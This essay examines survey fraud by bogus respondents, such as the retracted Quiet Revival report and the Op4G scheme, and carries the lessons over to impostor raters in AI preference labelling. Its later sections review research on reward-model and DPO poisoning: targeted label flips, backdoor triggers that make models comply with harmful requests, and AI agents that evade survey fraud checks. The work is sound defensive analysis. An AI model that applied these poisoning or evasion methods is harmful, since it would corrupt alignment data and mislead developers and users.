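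Another test used a question that almost nobody can truthfully answer yes to. In February 2022, Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a class SSGN submarine, which is nuclear-powered. Of those under 30, 12% said yes. Among those who said they were Hispanic, 24% said yes, compared with 2% of everyone else. Kennedy gives the sample as 569 people, so the subgroup figures are imprecise, but chance can hardly explain a difference that large.

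These percentages don't measure how many people lied about their identity, because a real 25-year-old can click yes without reading the question. They also undercount careless answers, because a respondent who clicks at random will say no about half the time.

Pew Research Center offers two explanations for why bogus respondents cluster in these groups. Researchers particularly want young and Hispanic respondents, so claiming to be young or Hispanic improves the chances of qualifying for a survey. Surveys also often ask about Hispanic ethnicity as a yes-or-no question, and bogus respondents tend to answer yes to such questions whatever the subject. In another Pew study, young and Hispanic opt-in respondents were much more likely than others to say yes to at least ten of 16 unrelated questions, on subjects from smoking to workers' compensation.

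The habit of saying yes could explain why some respondents falsely say they are Hispanic, but not why some falsely say they are young, because age isn't a yes-or-no question. Deliberate lying could explain both, and so could haphazard clicking, which Kennedy lists as a third possibility. Some careless respondents may also really be young. Pew says the precise reasons are hard to determine.

A poll from December 2023 showed how far this can mislead the public. The Economist and the polling company YouGov reported that 20% of US adults under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". The next month, Pew put the same question to 5,140 members of its randomly recruited panel, and 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. If the honest rate was 3%, about 18% of the young sample would have to be bogus to produce the 20% figure if every bogus respondent agreed with the statement,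 or about 36% if only half of them did.

Careless answers matter less when many people would honestly answer yes than when the true rate is close to zero, where nearly every careless yes adds to the error. The estimated share of Hispanic adults with a retirement savings account was 34% in the opt-in panels and 31% in the random-address panels. Both were well above the benchmark of 17%, so opt-in recruitment was not the main problem for that question.

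Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, warns against dismissing all opt-in polls because of the Holocaust question. He points out that in the 2020 presidential election, opt-in polls were more accurate than polls with random samples. Both findings can be true because an election poll asks a large population about a common choice. Sides recommends particular caution when a result depends on a small subgroup and a controversial subject. A reward model with heavily weighted raters often depends on both. Pew Research Center (2026) later tested ways of screening out bogus respondents in a study of 11,114 opt-in respondents, published in August.

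### The survey that found a religious revival

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report on churchgoing in England and Wales. It compared two online YouGov surveys, one of 19,101 adults in 2018 and one of 13,146 in 2024. The share who attended church at least once a month had risen from 8% to 12%, and from 4% to 16% among people aged 18 to 24. The press widely covered the report as evidence that young people were returning to Christianity.

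Surveys of random samples did not show this rise. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of adults who were Christian and attended church at least monthly fell from 12% in 2018 to 9% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?*. Among those aged 18 to 34, it fell from 8% to 6%, while in the YouGov surveys it more than tripled. The random survey reached only about 700 young adults in each of those years, so the two-point fall could be chance, but a tripling would have been unmistakable. The survey also moved from face-to-face interviews to online questionnaires in 2020. If people overstate their churchgoing to an interviewer, this change may explain some of the decline, but it could hardly have hidden a large increase.

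After the Bible Society withdrew its report, the research institute NatCen published *No revival in sight* (2026), which includes results from autumn 2025. Among people under 35, 4% said they attended a Christian service at least weekly, compared with 5% in 2018. Among all adults, the figure fell from 8% to 5%.

The Bible Society withdrew the report on 26 March 2026. It said it had asked YouGov about the data repeatedly over 15 months and been reassured each time. Church Times' *Bible Society says its Quiet Revival report was based on a ‘faulty’ survey* (2026) reports that the survey's checks did not properly exclude people outside the UK, people who tried to take the survey more than once, or people who answered inattentively or at random. The Bible Society blamed human error at YouGov. YouGov accepted full responsibility but described the problem more mildly, saying it had not applied some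 of the available anti-fraud measures "in the optimal way".

The design of the survey made the failure worse. Religious practice in Britain varies a lot by ethnicity, so YouGov set interlocking quotas for age and ethnicity. These require, for example, a certain number of young black people, rather than separate numbers of young people and black people. YouGov wanted a representative sample of young people within each ethnic group, including those most likely to attend new evangelical and charismatic churches. But these quotas divide the sample into small cells that are hard to fill, and anyone who claims the right combination of attributes helps to fill them.

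YouGov says fraud has a bigger impact in hard-to-reach groups because fewer genuine respondents are available to outnumber the false ones, and because fraudsters target groups that they expect to receive more surveys and more rewards. In one survey, it found more fraudulent respondents than was typical of its polls at the time. They were concentrated in the groups that the survey emphasised, and there were enough of them to move the main result by a few percentage points.

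YouGov has not said how many respondents were fraudulent, but we can roughly calculate how many it would take to produce the reported rise. Suppose 4% of people aged 18 to 24 still went to church at least monthly in 2024. If every fraudulent respondent claimed to attend monthly, one in eight respondents in the age group would have to be fraudulent to raise the figure to 16%. Respondents who picked a frequency at random would also raise it. The British Social Attitudes question offers seven frequencies, three of which are monthly or more often. If fraudulent respondents chose at random from that list, they would have to make up nearly a third of the age group. So careless respondents with no interest in religion could have produced much of the apparent revival.

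Outsiders can't test that explanation because the full data are not public. David Voas, a social scientist at University College London, told reporters that experts had been warning the Bible Society about bogus respondents for most of a year, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival*. Chris Curtis, a market researcher who once worked for YouGov, says in the same article that apparent bots are often large numbers of fake or semi-automated accounts that one person controls to collect the payments.

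YouGov says fewer than 1% of its UK panellists now fail its fraud tests, but this is an average over the whole panel. If the failures cluster in scarce groups, as YouGov's explanation implies, they could still make up a large part of one group.

The Bible Society maintains that young people are becoming more committed to Christianity, and cites Bible sales, adult baptisms and other surveys. It commissioned a repeat of the YouGov survey, with about 13,000 respondents, and planned further surveys with random samples. It hoped to report in the autumn, but no results had appeared by early December 2026.

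### When the supplier organises the fraud

A developer who buys labels from a contractor depends on the contractor's honesty as well as the raters'. In April 2025, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of eight people over fabricated survey data. Two market research firms, Op4G and Slice, had billed clients about $10 million for the data. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* announced the plea of Ryan Stoudt, a sales executive at both firms.

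In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Stoudt accepted that from about 2014, managers at Op4G recruited employees, relatives and friends to take surveys repeatedly while posing as ordinary members of the public. The managers called these people "ants", and some took part themselves. The ants worked in the United States, Serbia, India, Brazil and elsewhere, and each had an identification number and was paid for every survey.

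Organisers told the ants how to answer the screening questions. In March 2020, Stoudt sent his colleagues the details of a survey of adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who used a biologic drug. It paid $6 and took two to five minutes. He listed four categories of patient to fill, such as people who had taken the drug and stopped, and added, "Quotas are based on the response, not the respondent". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*, the instructions also covered how long to stay on each survey and encouraged using virtual private networks to hide the ants' locations. Organisers gave these instructions because clients discarded surveys that someone had finished too fast or repeated from one internet address.

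The managers sometimes mixed false answers with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs". False work helped generate about 90% of the firms' revenue over six years, but because of the mixing, this doesn't mean that 90% of the answers were false.

Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) reports that prosecutors traced the fraud to the difficulty of finding people who met some clients' requirements. A contractor that promises 500 patients and finds 50 must admit the shortage, lose money on further recruitment or invent the rest. Developers who order labels from a scarce group put contractors in the same position, particularly if the developers pay per completed label and never meet the raters.

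The effect on results varied. Researchers retracted their 2023 study of young adults with cancer because they had lost confidence in its conclusions, although they couldn't establish that the data were false. An FBI agent told David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, that there was no way to know how much of the data from his mindfulness survey was fake. Victorson discarded the survey and collected all the data again. His main findings held, with slightly different numbers.

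Individual workers also trade accounts. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the psychologist Leib Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker IDs for MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. He also found social networks where people shared advice on getting into surveys. Much of what looked like automated answering came from people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money. MTurk workers also label training data, so this is the closest evidence to the case of raters. It shows that a market exists but not how large it is. A buyer takes over the seller's history and stated demographics, so a developer who checked the original owner could still be giving a weight of ten to someone else.

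### AI-generated respondents

Until recently, a person posing as a member of another group had to write plausible answers without knowing much about that group. Language models remove most of that difficulty. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys on its own and can answer consistently as a chosen persona. The agent evaded the detection methods then in use. An operator could therefore fake as many members of a scarce group as a survey would accept.

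The study also matters for the difference between fraud and attack. Euronews' *AI poses ‘existential threat’ to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (2025) quotes a passage on how AI agents can be "trivially programmed to systematically bias online survey outcomes". A person with many false accounts has to coach helpers or do the work alone, but an operator of AI agents can change one instruction to make them all favour the same side while each still gives believable answers to everything else.

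Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that survey contamination is real and substantial, but argue that Westwood overstates AI's role and confuses separate risks. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online research, and another used to advise it. A study with authors from Prolific found that chatbots had not yet infiltrated survey data, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who was not involved in the study, called it rigorous. She sees the broader problem as coordinated fraud by people, some of whom use language models.

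Raters could easily adopt that last practice by pasting two answers into a chatbot and submitting its choice. If many raters in a scarce group did this, their labels would agree with one another and look careful, but would record the chatbot's preferences instead of the group's.

### From survey answers to preference labels

Raters have much the same incentive as survey respondents to claim a scarce identity. They also work for money, and a developer who needs more members of a group may offer them more tasks or higher pay. Many raters work for weeks under contract, whereas a survey respondent may appear once for five minutes. The longer work makes a false identity more valuable, but it also gives the developer more opportunity to check each person, for instance with qualification tests. Because of these differences, Pew's percentages are not estimates of fraud among raters.

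The habit of saying yes carries over only to some rating tasks. It would affect a rater who is asked whether an answer is offensive, much as it affects survey respondents. A comparison between two answers has no yes option. The nearest equivalent is always choosing the answer on the left, which amounts to choosing at random if the developer randomises the order.

False respondents who choose at random can still partly undo the weighting, even without meaning to. In the earlier comparison, the ten genuine members of the group prefer answer B, the other 990 raters prefer A, and weighting was meant to give B a tenth of the total. If ten of the 990 claim to belong to the group and choose at random, each of the 20 apparent members has a weight of 5. The genuine members then contribute 5% of the total for B and the false ones about 2.5%. B gets 7.5% instead of 10%, and the best-fitting score gap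 in favour of A grows from 2.2 to 2.5.

If those ten people were attackers who all chose A, B would get 5% and the gap would be 2.9. The effects of attackers and careless raters differ more in a close contest. Suppose everyone else's labels divide almost evenly between A and B. Ten careless raters choosing at random, with 5% of the weight, would usually shift either answer's share by less than 1.6 percentage points from an even split, and these shifts would tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Ten attackers would shift it by 2.5 points in the same direction every time.

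Careless raters may also lean in one direction without meaning to. Someone in a hurry might always choose the longer answer, or the one with more headings, because it looks more thorough. If most careless raters use the same shortcut, their labels don't cancel out, and a reward model can learn the shortcut as though it were the group's preference. Similarly, the fraudulent survey respondents who made young Britons look devout probably had no view on the matter, but their errors all raised the measured rate of a rare behaviour.

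Most documented survey fraud was committed for money by people who had no stake in the answers. This suggests that a developer will encounter carelessness more often than sabotage. It is weaker evidence of how often people attempt sabotage, because careful attackers are harder to detect and few people gain much from changing a market survey. People could gain considerably more by controlling how a widely used AI system answers political or commercial questions.

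Survey researchers could also discover their mistake by checking their results against random samples for churchgoing and Holocaust denial, and against official figures for military service. A developer hires raters from a scarce group because it seldom has an independent measure of which of two chatbot answers that group prefers. If half of those raters are false, the developer will have no published figure to check the result against.

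## How many corrupted labels it takes to change a reward model

If impostors join a heavily weighted group, the damage they can do depends on how many labels it takes to change what a reward model learns. Security researchers usually measure poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, by the share of examples the attacker changes. In a 2026 experiment, researchers made a reward model clearly worse at recognising safe answers by reversing 0.5% of the preference labels, which they picked from the whole dataset. Reversing ten times as many at random made almost no difference. Paid raters can't pick from the whole dataset, so a few impostors are more likely to distort narrow topics than the model's general behaviour, even when their labels carry extra weight.

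### What an attacker controls

The weakest attacker can only label the pairs of answers they are assigned. A stronger one can also choose which pairs to label, or look through the finished dataset and choose which labels to reverse. The strongest supplies the prompts, the answers or both.

An ordinary paid rater has only the first power. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider a malicious annotator of this kind arguably the most realistic threat to preference data. Raters who can skip tasks also have a little of the second power, because they can pass over pairs that don't interest them. People who write their own prompts have part of the third. These include PRISM's participants and members of the public who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answers.

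Attackers also differ in what they know. A rater sees the pairs they label, but usually not the other raters' labels or the model in training. Most published attacks assume the attacker knows much more.

Many attacks use a trigger, a feature of the prompt (such as an unusual phrase) that sets off the behaviour the attacker wants. A paid rater can't insert a phrase into someone else's prompt. But Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that an attacker can leave the text alone and change only the labels on examples that share a subject. For instance, a rater could answer honestly except on questions about one company.

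The first attacks on preference data date from 2023 and 2024. RLHFPoison reversed labels to make the trained model write longer answers. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Researchers have since tried to establish how few changes are enough and what else an attacker needs.

### Chosen flips and random flips

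The clearest comparison comes from Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, based on Llama 3.2, on about 102,000 comparisons concerned with safety. They then reversed, or flipped, between 0.5% and 5% of the labels and trained the models again. They chose the flips in three ways:

- at random;
- by how far apart a reward model scored the two answers;
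- with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, which they used to find the labels that did most to teach the model about safety.

They tested each model on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is agreed to be better. The table shows the percentage of safety pairs that the larger model ranked correctly.

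| Labels flipped | Random | By score difference | By safety features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 94.7 | 93.2 | 86.9 |
| 1% | 94.5 | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| 2.5% | 93.9 | 87.8 | 82.2 |
| 5% | 93.9 | 81.1 | 75.1 |

Flipping about 500 labels chosen for their effect on safety lowered accuracy by eight points, while flipping about 5,000 labels at random lowered it by one. The pattern was the same in the smaller model.

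Flips chosen by safety features were also harder to notice. After 5% of labels were flipped this way, the larger model still ranked 90.5% of ordinary chat pairs correctly, slightly more than the clean model's 89.1%. When the same number of flips were chosen by score difference, it ranked only 54.5% correctly, not far above guessing, so any developer who tested the model would have seen that something was wrong.

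Random flips do little because honest labels on similar pairs outnumber them. Suppose 90% of raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Flipping 5% of all labels at random lowers this to 86%, and the best-fitting score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.8, so the refusal still scores higher. If an attacker instead concentrated all those flips on one kind of pair that makes up a tenth of the dataset, half the labels on such pairs would be reversed, leaving an even split and no score gap.

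The RewardBench figures record only which answer scores higher, not by how much, so random flips may have weakened the training signal more than the table suggests.

### How few flips could be enough

Shi and colleagues tested particular sets of label flips, while Kusaka and colleagues looked for the smallest set that would have a given effect. The attacker in the second study sees the entire labelled dataset but can change only the labels.

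The analysis begins with a simplified reward model whose score is a weighted sum of $n$ fixed features of the answer. Its fitted scores depend on the labels only through $n$ totals, one for each feature. If there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of labels produce the same totals and therefore the same reward model. An attacker can search these sets for the one that requires the fewest label changes. A large dataset is therefore not automatically safer, because it gives a well-informed attacker more sets to choose from. Adding features increases the number of labels the attacker must change.

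The researchers then tested this idea on real language models trained with DPO. They started with the 5% of labels that RLHFPoison would flip to lengthen the model's answers, and looked for a smaller set of flips meant to have the same effect. On Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons, they needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, or between 3.5% and 4% of the labels. On a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, they needed 8% to 13% fewer. On one of 3,820, they couldn't reduce the number of flips because the models had more features than there were training comparisons.

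On the largest dataset, flipping fewer labels weakened the attack. Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model, wrote answers 55% longer than normal after the original attack but only 27% longer after the one with fewer flipped labels. For Llama 2 13B, the increase fell from 163% to 127%. So even with full knowledge of the data, the attacker had to flip several percent of the labels to get a large effect on length.

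Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, give a lower limit on the number of flips. "Offline" here means that training uses a fixed dataset collected in advance. They study a simplified form of DPO in which flipping a label always changes the training gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, by the same amount. To make the model settle on a target of the attacker's choosing, the flips must cancel the pull of the honest labels away from that target. If that pull has size $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert$, the number of flips must be at least

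$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is a setting in DPO that scales how strongly each comparison affects training.

The true number may be much higher, because flips reinforce one another only if their pairs differ in similar ways. The combined effect of 100 flips can be up to 100 times that of one flip if all the pairs differ in the same way, such as one answer being longer, but it is at most ten times that of the strongest flip if the pairs differ in completely unrelated ways. Yang and colleagues use this to identify cases where no attack with a given number of flips can succeed.

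Their experiments used small samples from a public dataset of human preferences. The attack needed 7 flips among 50 comparisons (14%) in one experiment and 10 among 401 (2.5%) in another. The researchers created each target by flipping a known set of labels, so they knew in advance that this many flips would be enough, and the figures don't estimate what a real attacker would need. The experiments show that an algorithm can find the right labels to flip, at least in data this small. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, proposes a defence that removes or gives less weight to the comparisons where a flip would have the most effect.

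### When attackers write the prompts

Some companies train on ratings from ordinary users as well as paid raters. These users choose the prompts, but the model writes the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user with no special access could teach a model false claims through these ratings. Their simulated attacker wrote prompts that sometimes led the model to produce a false statement, and gave positive feedback when it did.

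In one experiment, researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They used KTO, a method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

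The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It repeated the false facts in only 16% of its answers, even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, though it wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do, such as writing careless code, than to make it contradict what it has learned. They also repeated the attack with DPO and call the results comparable, but their figures, 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers, are far lower than for KTO.

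In the multiple-choice tests, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers think this is because the clean examples covered other topics and so didn't contradict the false claim.

Theoretical work by Nika and colleagues from 2025 seems to suggest the opposite. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number of comparisons an attacker must add to an offline dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size. If so, collecting twice as many honest labels would double the number the attacker needs.

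The two findings may both be right, because they concern different kinds of target. Collecting more honest labels makes an attack harder if those labels are relevant to what the attacker wants to change. Another 10,000 labels about cooking or grammar won't help if the attacker's target is something few honest labels cover. This suggests comparing the number of corrupted labels in a rater pool with the number of honest ones on similar prompts, not with the size of the whole dataset.

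### From a corrupted preference to corrupted text

A reward model can learn an attacker's preference without the language model acting on it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, measured both steps using DPO. They tried to make two models speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. They poisoned one in ten training pairs so that the preferred answer criticised AI and the rejected answer gave similar information without the criticism.

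After training, the models assigned a higher probability to the critical answer than to the other one in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. But when they answered new prompts about AI, only 30% and 7% of their answers were critical, up from 1%. This may be because DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, which doesn't necessarily make the model likely to write similar answers.

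The researchers had more power in this attack than a paid rater has, because they wrote the answers. The attack also used DPO, so it isn't direct evidence about training a language model against a separate reward model. But it does mean that we can't use the fall in accuracy that Shi and colleagues found to judge how badly a language model trained with those reward models would behave.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect through to the finished language model. The researchers tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model comply with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appeared. Developers usually train a model on example answers before they train it on preferences, and the researchers could poison either stage or both. They tested four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

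Poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect by itself. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests worked at first, but the backdoor seemed to disappear after clean preference training. That training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it, so poisoning both stages brought it back in the larger models, though the smallest one resisted it.

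DPO was much more vulnerable. Poisoning 1.5% of its comparisons, with no earlier poisoning, made one model comply with 92.8% of harmful requests containing the phrase, and poisoning 2% raised this to 100%. Training through a separate reward model therefore looks considerably safer against this kind of attack than training on the labels directly.

The experiment is only partly relevant to impostors, because a paid rater can't add the phrase to the prompts. It is more relevant if the same contractor supplies both the example answers and the comparisons. A developer who tested each stage separately could then miss a problem caused by the two together.

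### From corrupted labels to corrupted weight

All these experiments report the share of examples that the attacker corrupted. But in the weighted pool of 1,000, three impostors in the scarce group supply 0.3% of the labels but hold 2.3% of the weight. The next table shows how many impostors it would take for their share of the weight to match the shares corrupted in the experiments, if everyone supplies the same number of labels.

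| Share of total weight | Impostors needed with equal weights | Impostors needed in the weighted group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 2 |
| 2.5% | 26 | 4 |
| 5% | 53 | 10 |
| 10% | 112 | Impossible |

Impostors can't reach 10%, because that is the whole group's share. Below that limit, weighting makes an attack several times cheaper in people.

The experimental results don't apply directly to the figures in this table. Treating 2.3% of the weight as equivalent to 2.3% of the labels is an inference, and there are several reasons to think it overstates what impostors can do.

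Extra weight doesn't give a rater more prompts. In the simplified setting that Yang and colleagues study, multiplying a label's weight by ten would multiply the effect of flipping it by ten, exactly as if the dataset contained ten copies of that comparison, so the minimum number of flips would fall by a factor of ten. But ten copies of one comparison all push the model in the same direction, while flips on ten different comparisons can teach it something more general, such as a preference for one company's products across many kinds of question.

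A heavily weighted label also pulls less on the scores as the model learns it. Its pull is its weight times $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is how much higher the model scores the label's preferred answer than the other one. With three impostors in the group, each of their labels has a weight of 7.7, compared with 0.91 for an ordinary label. If the two answers start with equal scores, the impostor's label has a pull of 3.9 and the ordinary label has a pull of 0.46. Once the impostor's preferred answer scores three points higher, the pull of the impostor's label has dropped to 0.37, less than that of an ordinary label the model hasn't yet learned. A large model may be able to reach that point by memorising the comparison, with little change to its scores elsewhere.

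Raters also don't choose their prompts. In the dataset used by Shi and colleagues, the 0.5% of labels that would do the most damage if flipped were on about 510 comparisons. If 1,003 raters had shared the work equally and at random, three impostors would have received one or two of those comparisons between them. Even with a weight of 7.7, flipping those labels would count for about as much as a dozen ordinary flips.

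The impostors could instead reverse all of their labels, about 305. The closest result is for random flips, because the impostors wouldn't be choosing the most damaging comparisons. Flipping 2.5% of labels at random lowered the larger model's safety accuracy by only one point. On this evidence, three impostors would hardly change how such a model ranks safe and unsafe answers in general.

Finally, the experiments count only labels that the attacker changed, and an impostor's label will often match the one an honest rater would have given. If impostors always choose the longer answer and honest raters choose it 60% of the time, only 40% of the impostors' labels are reversed. The impostors hold 2.3% of the weight, so reversed labels make up about 0.9% of the total weight.

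The same reasoning applies to careless raters, since someone who chooses at random reverses about half the labels an honest person would give. Ten careless raters in the scarce group, who together hold 5% of the weight, have about the same effect as flipping 2.5% of labels at random. The experiments suggest that this would change few of a reward model's rankings, unless the careless raters share a shortcut such as choosing the longer answer.

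These arguments offer little reassurance about narrow topics. In the earlier example, where six heavily weighted raters judged answers about their group's religion, two impostors among the six held 24% of the weight on that topic. They could identify the influential comparisons from the prompts, without searching the dataset. Few other people would have labelled anything similar, and Hillel and colleagues found that clean data failed to dilute an attack under that condition. A rater who answered honestly on everything else could do the most damage on such a topic and would be hard to distinguish from a group member with unusual opinions.

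### Attacks that affect one group

None of these experiments weighted raters by demographic group or included impostors who claimed a false identity, so they didn't test how representativeness weights affect an attack. The closest work concerns a group's dialect. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) added a small number of prompts in African American Vernacular English, paired with toxic replies based on stereotypes, to a dataset of example answers. They then trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the dataset.

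Poisoning about 1% of the data, roughly 40 examples alongside 4,000 clean ones, made the smaller model's replies to prompts in the dialect markedly more toxic, while its replies to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little. The effect was stronger in the larger model.

The attackers in this experiment wrote both the prompts and the replies, and there were no preference labels, so the 1% figure can't be applied to raters. The pattern of harm is still relevant, because a test in standard English alone would have missed most of it, and the people affected belonged to the kind of group that representativeness weights are supposed to help. If impostors joined such a group, their greatest influence would also be on prompts like these.

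## Checking who the raters are before their labels count

Before training starts, a developer can change how many impostors and how many genuine members a scarce group of raters contains. Screening should remove impostors, but it often removes genuine members too. Every genuine member it removes adds weight to the people left in the group, including any impostors it missed. In August 2026, Pew Research Center published a test of three screening methods. Two of them removed many careless respondents, but matching people's names and addresses to voter records left a worse sample than no screening. The test involved survey respondents, so it is only an analogy for raters, though some of the same companies supply both.

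### Where to recruit

The choice of supplier can matter more than any later check. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two online marketplaces in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They found signs of AI use among 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon's MTurk. They also found closely related internet addresses among 41% of participants on MTurk and none on Prolific, which may mean that some MTurk participants were working together. The researchers had accepted only people with an approval rate above 98% for their earlier work, so a high approval rate gave little protection on MTurk.

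Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, show why approval ratings reveal so little. They collected ChatGPT histories from 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 study submissions by those workers. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions. Clients approved 99.6% of these and 99.7% of the rest. They also paid for all 60 ChatGPT-assisted submissions to studies whose instructions explicitly banned AI.

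Other estimates are much higher. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports obvious AI involvement in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tested for AI agents that complete surveys on their own. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed the tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. But *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere.

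Prolific funded the study of 5,200 respondents, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify its results because the company hasn't released its detector. Sehgal and colleagues worked independently of Prolific, but they relied on people willing to hand over their chat histories and couldn't see any use of other chatbots.

The study of 5,200 respondents also found that companies that manage their own panels provided better human answers than marketplaces that pool people from many sources. This difference was several times larger than the effect of AI. The direct panels charged more but were the most economical once the researchers set a minimum standard of quality. Prolific benefits from this finding because it sells access to its own panel, but the large gap that Xu and Malkin found supports it. A developer who uses a contractor should therefore ask where the contractor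 finds its raters, including whether any come from a marketplace.

### Asking about membership without revealing the answer

A developer can ask all applicants the same background questions before saying which groups the project needs, because applicants who see an advertisement for Hispanic raters under 30 know what to claim. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends recruiting in two stages, assessing participants in a first study and inviting them to the main one later. For raters, the first stage could be a short paid task that includes the background questions. The developer would then invite people without telling them which answers qualified them.

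The format of the question matters too. Pew's questionnaire asked people to pick their year of birth from a menu, which gives no hint of the age group the researchers want. But it asked about Hispanic origin as a yes-or-no question, so people who habitually say yes would be counted as Hispanic. If the question instead offered eight origins in random order, someone clicking at random would pick any given one about an eighth of the time, rather than half the time.

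Asking the same question again some weeks later removes most honest mistakes. In the earlier example, a 1% error rate among outsiders added about ten false members to the scarce group. If a second mistake is independent of the first, requiring the same answer twice leaves only 0.1 false members on average, though it also excludes about 0.2 of the ten genuine members. Repetition does little against people who lie and remember what they said. People of mixed heritage or uncertain faith may honestly describe themselves in different ways, so a changed answer is a reason to ask the person about it, not to dismiss them.

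### Pew's test of three screening methods

In November 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 US adults from an online marketplace and applied all three methods to the whole sample. Everyone could finish the survey, so the researchers could see whom each method would have removed and how the results would have changed.

The first method used trap questions, to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Two appeared in lists that looked like ordinary screening questions, where 6% of respondents said they used Fizzypress, an invented social network, and 9% said they had received payments from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. Later, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, a class with only two ships. In all, 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions.

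The second method was Sentry, a commercial prescreening system from CloudResearch, which also supplied the sample. Sentry asks a few questions before the survey and checks whether written answers are relevant. It also checks data from the person's device, browser and location for signs that they are misrepresenting themselves. Nearly half of the respondents (48%) failed at least one check. Of those, 70% had a problem with a written answer and 47% said yes too readily, but only 7% failed a check for fraudulent behaviour.

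For the third method, Pew asked respondents for their name and home address and looked them up in a commercial database of US voters. About half (49%) agreed to provide them, and 73% of those matched a record. Keeping only the matched respondents would have removed 64% of the sample.

Pew reweighted each version of the sample to match the population and compared the versions on three signs of careless answering. The order effect in the table is how much more often people chose an answer when it came first, averaged over 13 questions.

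| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions** | | | | |
| All adults | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| Hispanic | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
| **Problematic written answer** | | | | |
| All adults | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| **Order effect, percentage points** | | | | |
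| All adults | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Hispanic | 12 | 5 | 6 | 16 |

Some of the improvement follows from what the methods screen for. People who say yes to everything will fail a yes-or-no trap question, and Sentry directly checks for yes-saying and poor written answers. Order effects are a more independent test, and closer to raters' work, since raters making comparisons also choose between options on a screen. Trap questions and prescreening both roughly halved order effects. On a question about undocumented immigrants, the order effect among young adults fell from 15 points to 7 with trap questions and 10 with prescreening, but rose to 29 with voter-file matching.

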